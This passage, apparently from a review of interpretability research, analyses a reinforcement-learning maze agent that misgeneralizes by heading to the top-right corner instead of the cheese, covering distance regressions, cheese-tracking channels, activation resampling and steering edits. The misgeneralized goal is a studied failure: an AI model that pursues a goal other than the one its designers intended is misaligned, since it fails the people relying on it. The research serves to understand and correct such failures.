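- the cheese and the top-right 5-by-5 region
- the decision square and the top-right square
- the decision square and the top-right 5-by-5 region

The eleventh was the distance of the cheese from the bottom-left corner of the game grid.

They combined these predictors with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. If $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the distances in a maze, the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese is

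$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \cdots + w_kx_k)}}$$

Fitting the model means choosing the constant $b$ and the coefficients $w_i$ that best match the recorded outcomes. A negative coefficient means a longer distance makes cheese less likely. The team used an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so pushes unhelpful ones towards zero. They fitted the model on 80 percent of the runs, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over many random splits.

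Six of the 11 predictors beat the baseline when used alone. All six had negative coefficients, so the agent was less likely to go to the cheese when these distances were greater. The table gives the accuracy of each of the six alone and its coefficient in the model that used all six.

| Distance | Accuracy alone | Coefficient with the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to 5-by-5 region, straight line | 77.5% | +0.282 |
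| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% | −2.522 |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 76.1% | −0.523 |
| Cheese to decision square, steps | 75.4% | −1.200 |
| Cheese to 5-by-5 region, steps | 73.5% | −0.003 |
| Cheese to top-right square, steps | 73.2% | +1.142 |

The coefficients come from the full write-up of the statistics by Peli Grietzer, a team member. Mini and colleagues print the third as +0.523, evidently a misprint, because they also describe it as one of the three whose sign never changed.

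### Distances that rise and fall together

Together the six distances predict 84.1 percent of outcomes correctly, but two of the coefficients have changed sign. The distances are so closely related that the regression can't tell their effects apart. A standard measure of this is the variance inflation factor,

$$\mathrm{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - R^2}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of one predictor's variation that the others account for. Statisticians often treat a value above 4 as a warning. The two straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner had values of about 108, which means that the other predictors account for 99 percent of the variation in each.

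This is the same difficulty as dividing credit between CoinRun's coin and wall. If two distances are nearly equal in every maze, only the sum of their coefficients has much effect on the predictions. Coefficients of −2.5 and +0.3 fit almost as well as −1.1 and −1.1, and a small change in the data can switch the regression from one pair to the other.

The team therefore looked for coefficients that kept their sign whichever runs and whichever other predictors went into the regression. Over 2,000 random splits, only three did:

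- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

They also tried 200 random subsets of the predictors. The coefficients for the two distances from the decision square never changed sign. Mini and colleagues report the same for the distance to the corner, but Peli reports that its sign flipped a few times. That would not be surprising in subsets that also contained its near-duplicate.

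A model with only these three distances, in the order listed, is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.355\, -\, 1.405x_1\, -\, 0.577x_2\, -\, 0.516x_3)}}$$

The distances must be rescaled, because with raw distances of ten squares the formula would give the mouse almost no chance of reaching the cheese. If zero stands for an average distance, as in the usual rescaling, the mouse has a 79 percent chance of reaching the cheese when all three distances are average. Moving the cheese one rescaled unit further from the corner, with the other two distances unchanged, lowers this to 49 percent. Mini and colleagues warn against reading much into the sizes of the coefficients and trust their signs more.

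This model is right 82.4 percent of the time. In 1,000 mazes it would make 176 errors where the baseline would make 286, so it removes

$$\frac{82.4 - 71.4}{100 - 71.4} \approx 0.38$$

or about 38 percent of the baseline's errors. More than half of that improvement comes from the distance between the cheese and the corner, which reaches 77.3 percent accuracy by itself.

An earlier version of the analysis included a fourth factor, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5-by-5 corner region. Its coefficient was positive, so the mouse seemed to take the cheese more often when the region was further away, which was the opposite of what the team had expected. Used alone, this distance predicted slightly worse than the baseline, and the team dropped it as a statistical artifact. However, an unstable sign does little harm to prediction as long as new mazes come from the same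 generator. One five-distance model that includes the dropped factor reaches 84.5 percent accuracy. The three-distance model is slightly less accurate but easier to interpret.

### How good the evidence is for each distance

A regression can't show that a distance causes the mouse's choice. This one is weaker still because it records only whether the mouse reached the cheese. The mouse's actions are partly random, so a longer path gives it more chances to go astray. If it had a 2 percent chance at each step of wandering off for good, it would complete a 10-step path 82 percent of the time and a 30-step path only 55 percent of the time, even if distance had no influence on its decision.

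The team dealt with this by editing mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, the probability of the first move towards the cheese reliably fell. This is good evidence that the number of steps affects the decision itself. The test used only the altered mazes and the policy's output, not the hidden layers. Similar edits supported the influence of the distance between the cheese and the corner.

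The role of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is much less certain. Its correlation with the number of steps is 0.886, so each can largely substitute for the other. Dropping the straight-line distance from the three-distance model lowers accuracy from 82.4 to 81.7 percent, and dropping the number of steps instead lowers it to 81.9 percent. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance made no difference, although the team's other findings held up. Suitable maze edits were hard to construct and gave mixed results.

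The evidence from the other networks is also mixed. Mini and colleagues fitted the same model to each network from $n = 3$ to $n = 15$, using about 550 mazes for each. The number of steps and the distance to the corner had negative coefficients in all 13 networks. The coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

Before the project began, Turner predicted this influence from the situations in which training had rewarded the agent, and proposed testing for it. That makes it a real forecast, but it is the least well supported of the three results. Mini and colleagues nevertheless conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it. Peli calls the evidence weak but suggestive, which fits the numbers better.

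### What the model leaves open

The analysis gives two reliable rules for predicting this agent's behavior. The mouse takes the cheese more often when the cheese is a short walk from the decision square, and more often when the cheese is near the top-right corner. A team member posting as monte m plotted the second pattern as a heat map over 10,000 mazes, showing how often the mouse found cheese at each offset from the corner. The success rate was perfect in the training region and fell nonlinearly with distance from it.

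The model still makes 176 errors in 1,000 mazes, and it is unclear how many are avoidable because the team ran the agent only once per maze. If the agent would take the cheese in 70 percent of repeated runs of a maze, even a perfect model would be wrong in 30 percent of them. Running each maze a hundred times and comparing the success rate with $p$ would show how much of the error comes from the model and how much from the agent's randomness.

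A prediction of "no cheese" does not specify where the mouse will go. In some mazes, it reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. In one that the team studied closely, it settled on the right-hand side, far below the 5-by-5 region. The team expected to find one drive towards the cheese and one towards the corner, so they at first treated such cases as exceptions, but they later decided that this was a mistake. The regression could not have revealed the mistake because it counts a mouse in the corner and a mouse stuck halfway up the right-hand side as the same outcome.

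Finally, the team fitted the model to thousands of runs with misplaced cheese. It can forecast the outcome in a new maze of the same kind, but someone who had seen only the training mazes, and had not yet watched the agent misgeneralize, could not have built it.

### What outsiders predicted

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, TurnTrout gave readers a detailed questionnaire that asked them to predict what the mouse would do when the cheese was outside the training region, which features of the maze would matter, and what the team would find inside the network. The post described the network as a goal misgeneralization agent, so respondents knew that it failed somehow.

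One respondent had already talked to the team about the results and tried to answer as if they had not. They expected the mouse to go to the top right unless the cheese was within about five squares, with the chance of it going to the cheese dropping sharply beyond that. They also expected straight-line distance to matter rather than path distance. They were right that nearness matters, but its effect was gradual, and the evidence supports path distance more than straight-line distance.

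Another respondent expected the mouse's route to depend on the size of the maze, with the mouse going straight to the cheese in very small mazes and to the top-right region first in very large ones. They were 75 percent confident that it would reach cheese in the top-left or bottom-right of very large mazes less than a third of the time. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* gives the closest published figure. With the cheese exactly in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes, the unmodified agent found it in 40 percent of them. That rate is higher than the respondent predicted, but it doesn't refute the prediction, which covered only very large mazes and set a time limit.

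A third respondent gave a probability for each distance, assuming the others stayed fixed. They gave 90 percent to the claim that success would be more likely when the cheese was closer to the top-right square in a straight line, and this distance had the strongest influence. They gave 92 percent to the same claim measured in steps, but that coefficient had the opposite sign when the regression included the other distances. For closeness between the cheese and the decision square, they gave 73 percent to the claim measured in steps, which has good support, and 70 percent to the straight-line version, which has only weak support.

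The questions about internals are harder to score. Respondents gave probabilities between 1 and 40 percent that the team could easily steer the mouse to a range of places in most mazes by editing at most 0.01 percent of activations. The team later found channels that track the cheese, and changing one activation out of 32,768 often redirected the mouse, though not to every part of the maze. Whether that counts as success depends on how wide "a range" has to be.

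Respondents also divided their probability among a single objective that the network plans for, several goals that different situations activate, and something stranger. Four of the five who gave figures put 10 percent or less on the single objective. The fifth put 80 percent on it, but mentioned recent work on the Procgen game Heist and may have answered after the results were public. The team concluded that the network has several context-dependent goals. However, the team was scoring a question that its own theory already answered, and not everyone accepted its conclusion.

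### Several drives or one discounted objective

The team worked from shard theory, Turner's proposal that reinforcement learning produces a collection of drives, called shards, each of which is stronger in situations like those where it was rewarded in training. On this view, the maze agent has something like a cheese shard and a corner shard, and cheese near the corner activates the cheese shard more strongly because it resembles the cheese seen in training.

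The simplest rival description is an agent with one fixed objective that discounts delayed rewards. Let the cheese be worth $V_c$ and lie $d_c$ steps from the decision square, and let the corner be worth $V_k$ and lie $d_k$ steps away. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the agent should choose the cheese when $\gamma^{d_c}V_c > \gamma^{d_k}V_k$, or equivalently when

$$d_c - d_k < \frac{\ln(V_c/V_k)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

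This inequality includes only numbers of steps, so two mazes with the same $d_c$ and $d_k$ should lead to the same choice, whatever the straight-line distances between the squares. Peli argues that the influence of straight-line distances therefore rules out simple objectives of this kind. The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is uncertain, so it adds little to that argument. The distance between the cheese and the corner supports it better, because it has a strong effect and is also missing from the inequality.

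Some of the evidence points the other way. In a maze without loops, the path from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square, so its length is $d_c + d_k$. When a regression holds $d_c$ fixed, a longer path therefore means that the corner is further from the decision square. The coefficient of +1.142 in the table is then naturally read as showing that the mouse takes the cheese more often when the corner is further away, as a discounting agent would. The coefficient on the discarded fourth factor was also positive.

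Peli considers these positive coefficients uninterpretable, partly because they are negative when each distance is used as the only predictor. But maze size could explain the change in sign, since the corner and the cheese both tend to be farther away in large mazes. The coefficients may still be artifacts of the correlations. Lengthening only the path to the corner in hand-edited mazes would test this, as lengthening the path to the cheese did for the other distance.

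A more elaborate single objective might also fit the behavior. Peli suggests an agent that discounts the future, receives more value each turn the closer it is to the top right, gains a fixed amount for sharing a square with the cheese, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent would be attracted to cheese near the corner because it could fetch it while giving up little of the value of being near the corner. Peli doubts that this objective would predict behavior well in detail but thinks it should be tested fairly.

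In the discussion under Peli's post, one commenter objected that the network was too weak to show how more capable agents make decisions, and predicted that better agents would act more as if they were pursuing a single goal. Turner replied that the network was more than large enough for its task, because a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer also learned to reach the cheese every time in training. The commenter then attributed the behavior more to the narrow training task, and suggested that letting cheese appear in 25 fixed squares scattered over the maze would produce an agent that nearly always finds it. Turner agreed that this might produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker, but expected the mixed behavior to persist under many smaller changes.

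They also discussed a bet on DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that builds a model of its environment. The commenter offered even odds that, after the same training, it would produce an agent that reaches the cheese in more than 90 percent of test mazes. Turner said this would be somewhat surprising. Such an agent would find the cheese more often, but its success rate alone would not show whether it had one objective or several drives that rarely conflict.

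Peli points out that choices at the decision square also can't show whether the agent has a single consistent objective or competing drives, because they capture only one moment in each maze. An agent with one objective should rank the cheese and the corner by the same standard wherever it stands, but one with competing drives might change its priorities as it moves. Testing this requires comparing the policy's action probabilities at many squares of the same maze.

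## Finding and testing the channels that track the cheese

The distance regression predicts fairly well when the mouse will pass up the cheese, but it doesn't explain why. The network might fail to detect cheese in unfamiliar places, or it might detect the cheese and steer the mouse to the corner anyway. The mouse's path would look the same in both cases, so Turner's team examined the network's activations.

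### Eleven channels picked out by eye

The maze network has three blocks, each containing one convolutional layer, a pooling step and two residual stages with two convolutional layers each. Mini and colleagues studied the output of the first residual stage in the second block, after eight of the network's 15 convolutional layers. This output has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 cells. The board is 25 squares wide, so each cell covers about one and a half squares in each direction and doesn't line up exactly with a single square.

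At this depth, information about an object has not spread far. Mini and colleagues note that a pixel in the top left corner of the image can affect only 25 of a channel's 256 cells, and cheese in the middle of the maze can affect about 100. An activation in one part of a channel therefore mostly reflects that part of the maze.

The team first ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and recorded which activations differed. Peli then looked through the affected channels using two tools the team had built, a maze editor and a display that redrew the activations whenever the maze changed. In channel 55, the activations were positive where the cheese was, usually around 0.6, and negative elsewhere, usually around −0.2. When the cheese moved left, the positive patch moved with it.

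Peli and Turner inspected all 128 channels in this way and found ten more that followed the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Together with the one already found, these are the eleven cheese-tracking channels. Peli and Turner identified them by eye, so other channels may carry fainter or less obvious signals about the cheese.

Moving the cheese was important for identifying these channels, because in a single image a bright patch near the cheese could be a response to a dead end or a nearby wall. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined still images of activations in a maze network from the same research. The first layer responded to walls, paths and corners. In a later layer, several channels were active near the mouse, but none was active only at the cheese. They suggest that the network may have learned to ignore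 the cheese because it was always in a similar place, or that the signal appears only in deeper layers. The eleven channels support the second explanation, at least for the network that Mini and colleagues studied, which could hardly have succeeded in training without detecting the cheese.

For the same reason, finding a cheese signal was unsurprising. One respondent to Turner's questionnaire had put an 80 percent probability on the team being able to recover the cheese's exact position from at least one layer, arguing that cheese has a distinctive color and that the task depends on finding it. This guess about the network's contents was right, at least in outline, and it came from thinking about the training task.

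Peli also set channel 55 to zero and examined the effect in dozens of mazes. To see the effect at a glance, the team drew an arrow at every open square, with horizontal and vertical components

$$x = p(\text{right}) - p(\text{left}), \qquad y = p(\text{up}) - p(\text{down})$$

With channel 55 at zero, the arrows consistently pointed slightly less strongly towards the cheese, and Peli saw no other effect. One would expect this if channel 55 contributes to pursuing the cheese but other channels carry much of the same information. The CoinRun agent likewise kept dodging many saws after it lost its main saw channel.

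### Swapping in activations from another maze

A channel that follows the cheese on screen might also carry other information, such as the layout of the walls, and its effect on the agent might come from that. Mini and colleagues tested this by resampling, which means replacing some of a network's activations with those from a different input. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on maze A and record the action probabilities.
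2. Generate maze B, which has different walls but has its cheese at the same place in the image. Run the network on it and save the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on maze A again, but overwrite the eleven channels with the saved activations. Leave the other 117 channels alone.
4. Let the network finish, and compare the new action probabilities with the original ones.

In symbols, let $h(m,c)$ be the activations of the eleven channels for a maze with walls $m$ and cheese position $c$, and let $r(m,c)$ be the activations of the other channels. The rest of the network, $G$, turns these into action probabilities. If the eleven channels carry only the cheese's position, then for any other set of walls $m'$,

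$$G\big(h(m',c),\, r(m,c)\big) = G\big(h(m,c),\, r(m,c)\big)$$

Changing the position to $c'$ as well should often change the agent's behavior. The hypothesis therefore implies two predictions about the edited network, either of which could turn out to be false.

Mini and colleagues counted how often the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square. Over 200 mazes, it did so 11 percent of the time when maze B had its cheese in the same place, and 40 percent when the cheese was somewhere else. With samples of this size, the standard errors are about 2 and 3.5 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

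If the hypothesis were exactly right, the first figure would be zero. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also weakly affect behavior through something other than the cheese's position.

The second figure is harder to judge because it shouldn't be expected to reach 100 percent. The top action may stay the same because the new position lies in the same direction from the decision square as the old one, because the agent is heading for the corner regardless of the cheese, or because some of the other 117 channels, which still come from maze A, carry the true position. A good benchmark would be how often the top action changes when the cheese itself moves from the old position to the new one. If that happened in 45 percent of mazes, the eleven channels would account for nearly all of the cheese's influence, but at 80 percent they would account for only about half.

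The effect of a swap also depends on where the cheese is in maze B. When it was in the top right, the mouse tended to go there, as though the cheese in maze A had moved. When it was in the bottom right, the mouse went to the top right in most of the published examples. The agent therefore treats a false cheese signal much as it treats real cheese, following it near the top-right corner and often ignoring it far from there.

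### A weaker result over the whole maze

A second measurement was less favorable. For each of 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues compared the action probabilities before and after the swap at every open square, not just the decision square. They used total variation distance, which for two sets of action probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

If a swap changes the probability of going up from 60 to 40 percent and of going right from 40 to 60 percent, the distance is 20 percent. As a control, they did the same with eleven channels chosen at random from the rest. The table gives the average changes and a smaller comparison between channel 55 and a randomly chosen channel.

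| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 alone | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 alone | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The cheese's position mattered for the cheese-tracking channels and made almost no difference for the controls, as the hypothesis predicts. But swaps that kept the cheese in the same place caused only about 30 percent less change than random swaps, although the reduction was more than 70 percent at the decision square. These same-place swaps also caused more change for the cheese-tracking channels than for the controls, whereas the hypothesis predicts that they should cause almost none.

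Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large effect on the agent's actions, and channel 55 does have more effect than channel 52. This could explain why both figures in the first row are high, but not why the same-place figure is so far from zero. A channel that carried only the cheese's position would produce no change when that position stayed the same, however influential the channel was. The channels probably also carry some information about the surrounding maze.

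They also point out that the average doesn't distinguish many trivial changes from a few important ones. In a maze with 100 open squares, a swap that shifted 80 percentage points of probability at the decision square and nothing elsewhere would average only 0.8 percentage points. One reader suggested weighting each square by how much time the mouse would spend there under the policy, which would reduce the influence of dead ends the mouse never enters. The decision-square test is more relevant than the average for predicting which way the mouse goes, but the averages show that "cheese position" is an incomplete description of the channels.

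The other information might travel in the channels' negative activations. The next residual stage begins by setting negative values to zero, so it can't use them. But a skip connection adds the stage's input to its output, so the negative values can still reach the third block. The team suspects these values are mostly noise. Resampling only the negative values would test this.

### Whether the channels encode a location or a motive

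The team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter on their write-up asked why they didn't call it the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Such a belief should change when the cheese moves, but a desire for cheese doesn't have to.

Peli replied that several channels encode the cheese's position, and that each seems to start a computation that encourages pursuit under slightly different conditions. Channels 42 and 88, for example, would be entry points to different cheese-seeking processes. Some evidence from integrated gradients supports this by suggesting that the rest of the network uses channels 42 and 55 quite differently. Another team member replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the network attracts the mouse to a place that normally contains the cheese. They argued that any motive must ultimately consist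 of parts that look like plain information processing, so a channel that feeds the cheese-seeking process counts as part of it.

The second reply settles the matter by definition, but overlooks a difference that is important for prediction. A location signal shows where the mouse would go if it went for the cheese, but a motive would also indicate whether it will go. The commenter made a related argument that editing the beliefs of a more capable agent, one that makes complicated plans, would not reliably control the kind of thing it does. The team agreed, and said they cared more about learning how such motives are built than about steering advanced systems this way.

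Resampling with the cheese in a new position can't distinguish the two descriptions, because both imply that the mouse may change course. Three other observations favor a location signal. First, false cheese in the bottom right usually failed to attract the mouse, so something later in the network affects whether the mouse acts on the signal. Second, swapping in activations from maze B, which had the cheese in the same place but different walls, seldom changed the top action. The path to the cheese usually has a different length in maze B, and path length affects whether the mouse goes for the cheese, so most of that influence probably comes from outside these channels. Third, information has spread only about five cells, or eight maze squares, by this layer, so in a large maze the activations around distant cheese can't yet reflect the mouse's position or the full path from the mouse to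 the cheese.

A direct test would use pairs of mazes with the cheese in the same position, where the agent goes for the cheese in one maze and ignores it in the other. A signal that only encodes the cheese's location should be equally strong in both, while a motive should be stronger where the agent goes for the cheese. A second test would keep the first half of the network fixed and retrain the rest to avoid cheese. If the agent learned this easily, the same activations would now be used to avoid cheese, and it would make little sense to call them a desire for it.

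### Less evidence about the corner

The team found no comparable set of channels for the corner, though the pull towards it makes the agent misgeneralize. Their method may be part of the reason, because they found the cheese-tracking channels by moving the cheese and watching what moved with it, and the top right of the image never moves. The dense layers at the end also have separate weights for each position, so they could favor routes to the upper right without any channel that marks the corner.

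The position of the maze's corner does vary, because small mazes have solid wall around them. Peli noticed that the mouse is drawn more strongly to the top right when it can reach a square close to the corner of the board. Mini and colleagues hypothesize that the network tracks a priority for going there, and they found an activation edit that strengthens the pull. They did not identify which channels carry that priority. One reader suggested looking for activations that correlate with the distance to the top-right-most reachable square, which would be an easy way to start.

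Trim and Grayston used saliency maps to study the corner. In a maze without cheese, the agent gave more than 80 percent probability to moving up. In another maze, where it could go up or left, it gave 96 percent to left, so it does not simply prefer moving up. With cheese in the bottom left, it gave 69 percent to moving right, and the map highlighted the mouse and a broad area in the top right but only faintly marked the cheese. When the cheese and the top right were equally far away, the map strongly highlighted the area near the cheese, but the mouse moved away from it.

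This last result led them to ask whether the corner was a subgoal that the agent visits before going for the cheese. To test this, they placed the mouse in the corner. It moved down with about 51 percent probability and left, towards the cheese, with less than 10 percent, which counts against the idea. A simpler explanation for the puzzling map is that saliency shows how much a region affects an output, but not in which direction. The cheese may have attracted the mouse, but less strongly than the corner did.

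These examples come from single mazes, so they don't show how common each response is. The informative numbers are action probabilities, which anyone can get by running the network on a chosen maze and reading its output. The question about subgoals came from the maps, but a behavioral test answered it.

### Betley's search among near-identical mazes

In July 2023, Betley investigated the question of the corner further in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*. Betley made two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the route to the cheese started upwards in one and to the right in the other. Any part of the network with the same activations in both mazes could not encode this difference, so Betley looked for the parts whose activations differed most.

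Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer stood out. Betley summed its activations over the whole grid for the two mazes and their rotated copies, eight mazes in all. The sum was 36.7 and 35.3 in the two of these eight where the route to the cheese led up, and at most 10.4 in the other six. In random mazes with cheese in the training region, a sum above 30 meant the cheese was almost certainly up.

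Betley then placed the mouse on the decision square of full-size mazes and kept only the mazes where the sum exceeded 30. The table shows how often the cheese or the corner lay upwards, and the direction of the mouse's most probable action, in 1,000 mazes of each kind.

| Situation at the decision square | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese is up, mouse goes up | 99.5% | 34.7% |
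| Corner is up, mouse goes up | 0.2% | 60.4% |
| Cheese is up, mouse goes another way | 0% | 4.4% |
| Corner is up, mouse goes another way | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The mouse went up in at least 95 percent of both kinds of maze, but up led to the cheese almost every time in the first kind and only 39 percent of the time in the second. Betley concludes that the final layers make the mouse more likely to go up when the sum is high, which works in training because the cheese is in that direction. When the cheese is elsewhere, the channel often indicates the way to the corner, and the final layers respond the same way.

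Betley therefore predicted that disconnecting the channel would help when the cheese is in the bottom right, because the mouse then seldom needs to go up. To test this, Betley set channel 121 to zero and ran the original and edited agents in 1,000 mazes. The mazes were 15 by 15 squares, because the agent almost never finds bottom-right cheese in the largest ones. The edited agent reached the cheese in 52 percent of the mazes, compared with 40 percent for the original. It succeeded in 157 mazes where the original failed, and failed in 35 where the original succeeded.

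The experiment is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. It is weaker evidence that the channel causes misgeneralization, because weakening any upward push should help when the cheese is at the bottom. A test with the cheese in the top left would show whether the same edit hurts performance there.

The failure also involves more than one channel. Channel 73 affects "right" almost exactly as channel 121 affects "up", and Betley lists eight others that seem to favor particular directions, though only 121 and 73 were checked on random mazes. Setting 16 important channels to zero in the original maze changed many action probabilities, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. That test is hard to interpret because some channels are never near zero in normal operation. Channel 7 of this layer, for example, ranges from about 20 to 55.

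Betley mentions two further limits. Decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region, and the comparison did not control for this. The maze generator also always makes certain squares open and others wall, so a channel with such a clear direction might not develop in less regular mazes.

The larger difficulty is that channel 121 is very close to the output, so the network may have largely chosen a route by that point. A channel that favors "up" when the mouse is about to go up towards the corner may only reflect that choice. Betley recognizes that this would still leave open why such channels respond to the route to the corner at all. One guess is that the agent first learned to go to the corner and only later to look for cheese, and that training stopped before the older habit disappeared. Researchers could test this with saved copies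 of the network from different stages of training.

### Detecting the cheese without going to it

The inspection showed that the eleven channels tracked the cheese as the team moved it throughout a maze, including into areas where the agent often ignores it. Failure to detect the cheese is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the agent goes to the corner. A behavioral test has trouble establishing this, because if hiding the cheese didn't change the agent's route, the network might have failed to detect the cheese or might have detected it without using the information. The inspection also showed that the signal is redundant across channels, so seeing little change after disabling one channel would not be enough to conclude that the cheese didn't matter.

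None of this improved the forecasts of what the unedited agent would do. The team's model of the agent's choices used only distances in the maze. Researchers could test whether activations help by recording them when the mouse is at the start, adding them to the three distances, and checking whether the model better predicts the agent's choices in new mazes. Activations recorded at the decision square would be much less useful, because by then the policy's output gives the probability of each move.

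Channel 121 also shows how internal evidence from training mazes could have led to a bad forecast. Someone who had examined only those mazes would have had good reason to label the channel "the cheese is up" and to expect a mouse that follows it to find the cheese. But among the mazes with cheese elsewhere and a high sum, going up would have been the wrong way to the cheese about 60 percent of the time.

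## Editing the maze agent, and whether edits repair the wrong goal

Turner's team also edited activations to control the mouse, and the first edit led them to the channels that track the cheese. If an edit can redirect the mouse, perhaps one can also correct it, so that it goes to the cheese wherever the cheese is. The team published three kinds of edit, all at the layer that contains the eleven cheese-tracking channels.

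Let $A(m,c,s)$ be that layer's 32,768 activations when the maze has walls $m$, the cheese is at $c$ and the mouse is at $s$, with $c=\varnothing$ for a maze without cheese. Each edit replaces $A$ with an altered $A'$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual.

### Moving the mouse with one activation

Mini and colleagues chose a target square in the maze, found the matching cell $(i^*,j^*)$ in the grid of channel 55, one of the eleven, and clamped it, which means holding it at a fixed value whatever the network computes:

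$$A'_{k,i,j}=\begin{cases}5.5 & \text{if } (k,i,j)=(55,i^*,j^*)\\ A_{k,i,j} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The mouse often went to the target and ignored the real cheese. Turner had suspected it would, but tried the edit before writing down a prediction. The value of 5.5 is about nine times the channel's usual activation at the cheese, and came from trying different strengths by hand on one maze.

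To measure the effect over whole mazes, they scored how strongly the policy favors each square. If the shortest path from the start to a square takes $n$ steps, with action $a_i$ at square $s_i$, the normalized path probability is

$$P=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

where $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the correct action. Taking the $n$th root stops distant squares from scoring low just because their paths are long. A mouse that takes every correct step with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 on a path of 5 steps or 50.

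Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes and targeted each open square in turn. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they set the matching cell to 1.0 in all eleven channels.

These scores are not success rates, and they can be high even when the mouse usually takes the wrong turn at the most important choice. Suppose a path has 20 steps, and the mouse takes each of 19 steps correctly with probability 0.95 but turns towards the target at the decision square, the one real fork, with probability 0.05. Its score is 0.82, although it follows the whole path only about 2 percent of the time. The probability of turning towards the target at the decision square would be more informative, and the team used that measure for the other two edits.

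The edit also worked much less well for squares far from the route between the start and the top-right corner. In a version that used seven of the channels, the average score was about 0.9 for squares on that route and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off it. The edit still raised the score at every distance, but the mouse tends to ignore a false cheese signal in the same places where it ignores real cheese.

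Placing real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than either version of the edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese outside the eleven channels. They are probably right, but the edit is also a crude imitation of real cheese, which changes a whole patch of cells in each channel by different amounts. A single large number may not have the same effect on later layers.

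Either way, this is discouraging for repair, because real cheese often fails to attract the mouse and the artificial signal is weaker than real cheese. Someone could try clamping channel 55 at the cheese's true position to strengthen the signal there. That would require a separate program to locate the cheese, and a program given the maze layout and the cheese's position could compute the route itself.

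### Subtracting the cheese

Another edit, which was the first that the team tried, changes the whole layer. The team ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at its starting square $s_0$, once with cheese and once without, and took the difference:

$$v=A(m,c,s_0)-A(m,\varnothing,s_0)$$

They called $v$ the cheese vector. They then added a multiple of it to the activations at every step of the episode:

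$$A'(m,c,s)=A(m,c,s)+\alpha v$$

Setting $\alpha=-1$ subtracts the vector and $\alpha=+1$ adds it. They tried other values, but these made no appreciable difference.

At the starting square, subtracting the vector is the same as hiding the cheese, because

$$A(m,c,s_0)-v=A(m,\varnothing,s_0)$$

Once the mouse moves, subtracting $v$ may no longer be exactly equivalent to hiding the cheese, because $v$ still comes from the starting square. But each activation at this depth depends on only part of the image, so the two can differ only if some activation depends on both the cheese and the mouse, at either its starting or its current square. This requires the mouse to be, or to have started, fairly close to the cheese.

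The team measured the effect at the decision square in 100 mazes. Subtracting the vector cut the median probability of the action leading to the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. Most of that probability went to the action leading to the top-right corner, and the probability of other actions, such as turning back, barely changed. As a control, they added random numbers of similar size to the activations, which made the policy partly incoherent. Disturbing the network therefore does not by itself explain the switch from cheese to corner.

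Adding the vector $v$ had almost no effect. The team had first supposed that $v$ represented a general motivation to seek cheese, in which case adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more. A general motivation should also apply across mazes, but the vector from one maze had no effect in a second maze they tried.

Peli suggested instead that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one place in the image. This would explain why adding it did nothing, since the network already detected the cheese. It also implied that a vector from one maze should work in another maze if the cheese is in the same place. The team tried this with two mazes that had different layouts and wall colors but the same cheese position, and it worked. Vectors also often worked when the cheese was up to two squares away in each direction.

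This is a good example of an edit prediction. The guess was based on one set of results and correctly implied another, and it was specific about when the edit should fail as well as when it should work. However, the evidence is mostly visual and comes from a small number of mazes. Subtracting the vector and removing the cheese produced nearly identical policies in some mazes but different ones in a few others. Mini and colleagues therefore describe hiding the cheese as an important approximation to what the edit does.

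Turner then tested the method on the other 14 maze networks, having deliberately avoided seeing any results from them. Turner recorded an 80 percent probability that it would clearly work on at least half, and it worked on nearly all. The exceptions were the network trained with cheese only in the corner square, which never goes out of its way for cheese, and the one trained with a 2-by-2 region, where the result was ambiguous because the mouse seldom goes for cheese anyway. In the network trained with a 6-by-6 region, adding the vector increased cheese-seeking in one maze. This is the only sign that adding it might ever help, and one maze is not enough to tell how often it would.

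Like the CoinRun weight edit, the cheese vector blinds an agent to an object. It seems to blind the agent more completely, but only to cheese near one location, whereas the CoinRun edit applied across the whole image. The cheese vector also requires an image of the same maze without cheese, and showing that image to the unedited network could produce much the same behavior.

### Strengthening the pull of the corner

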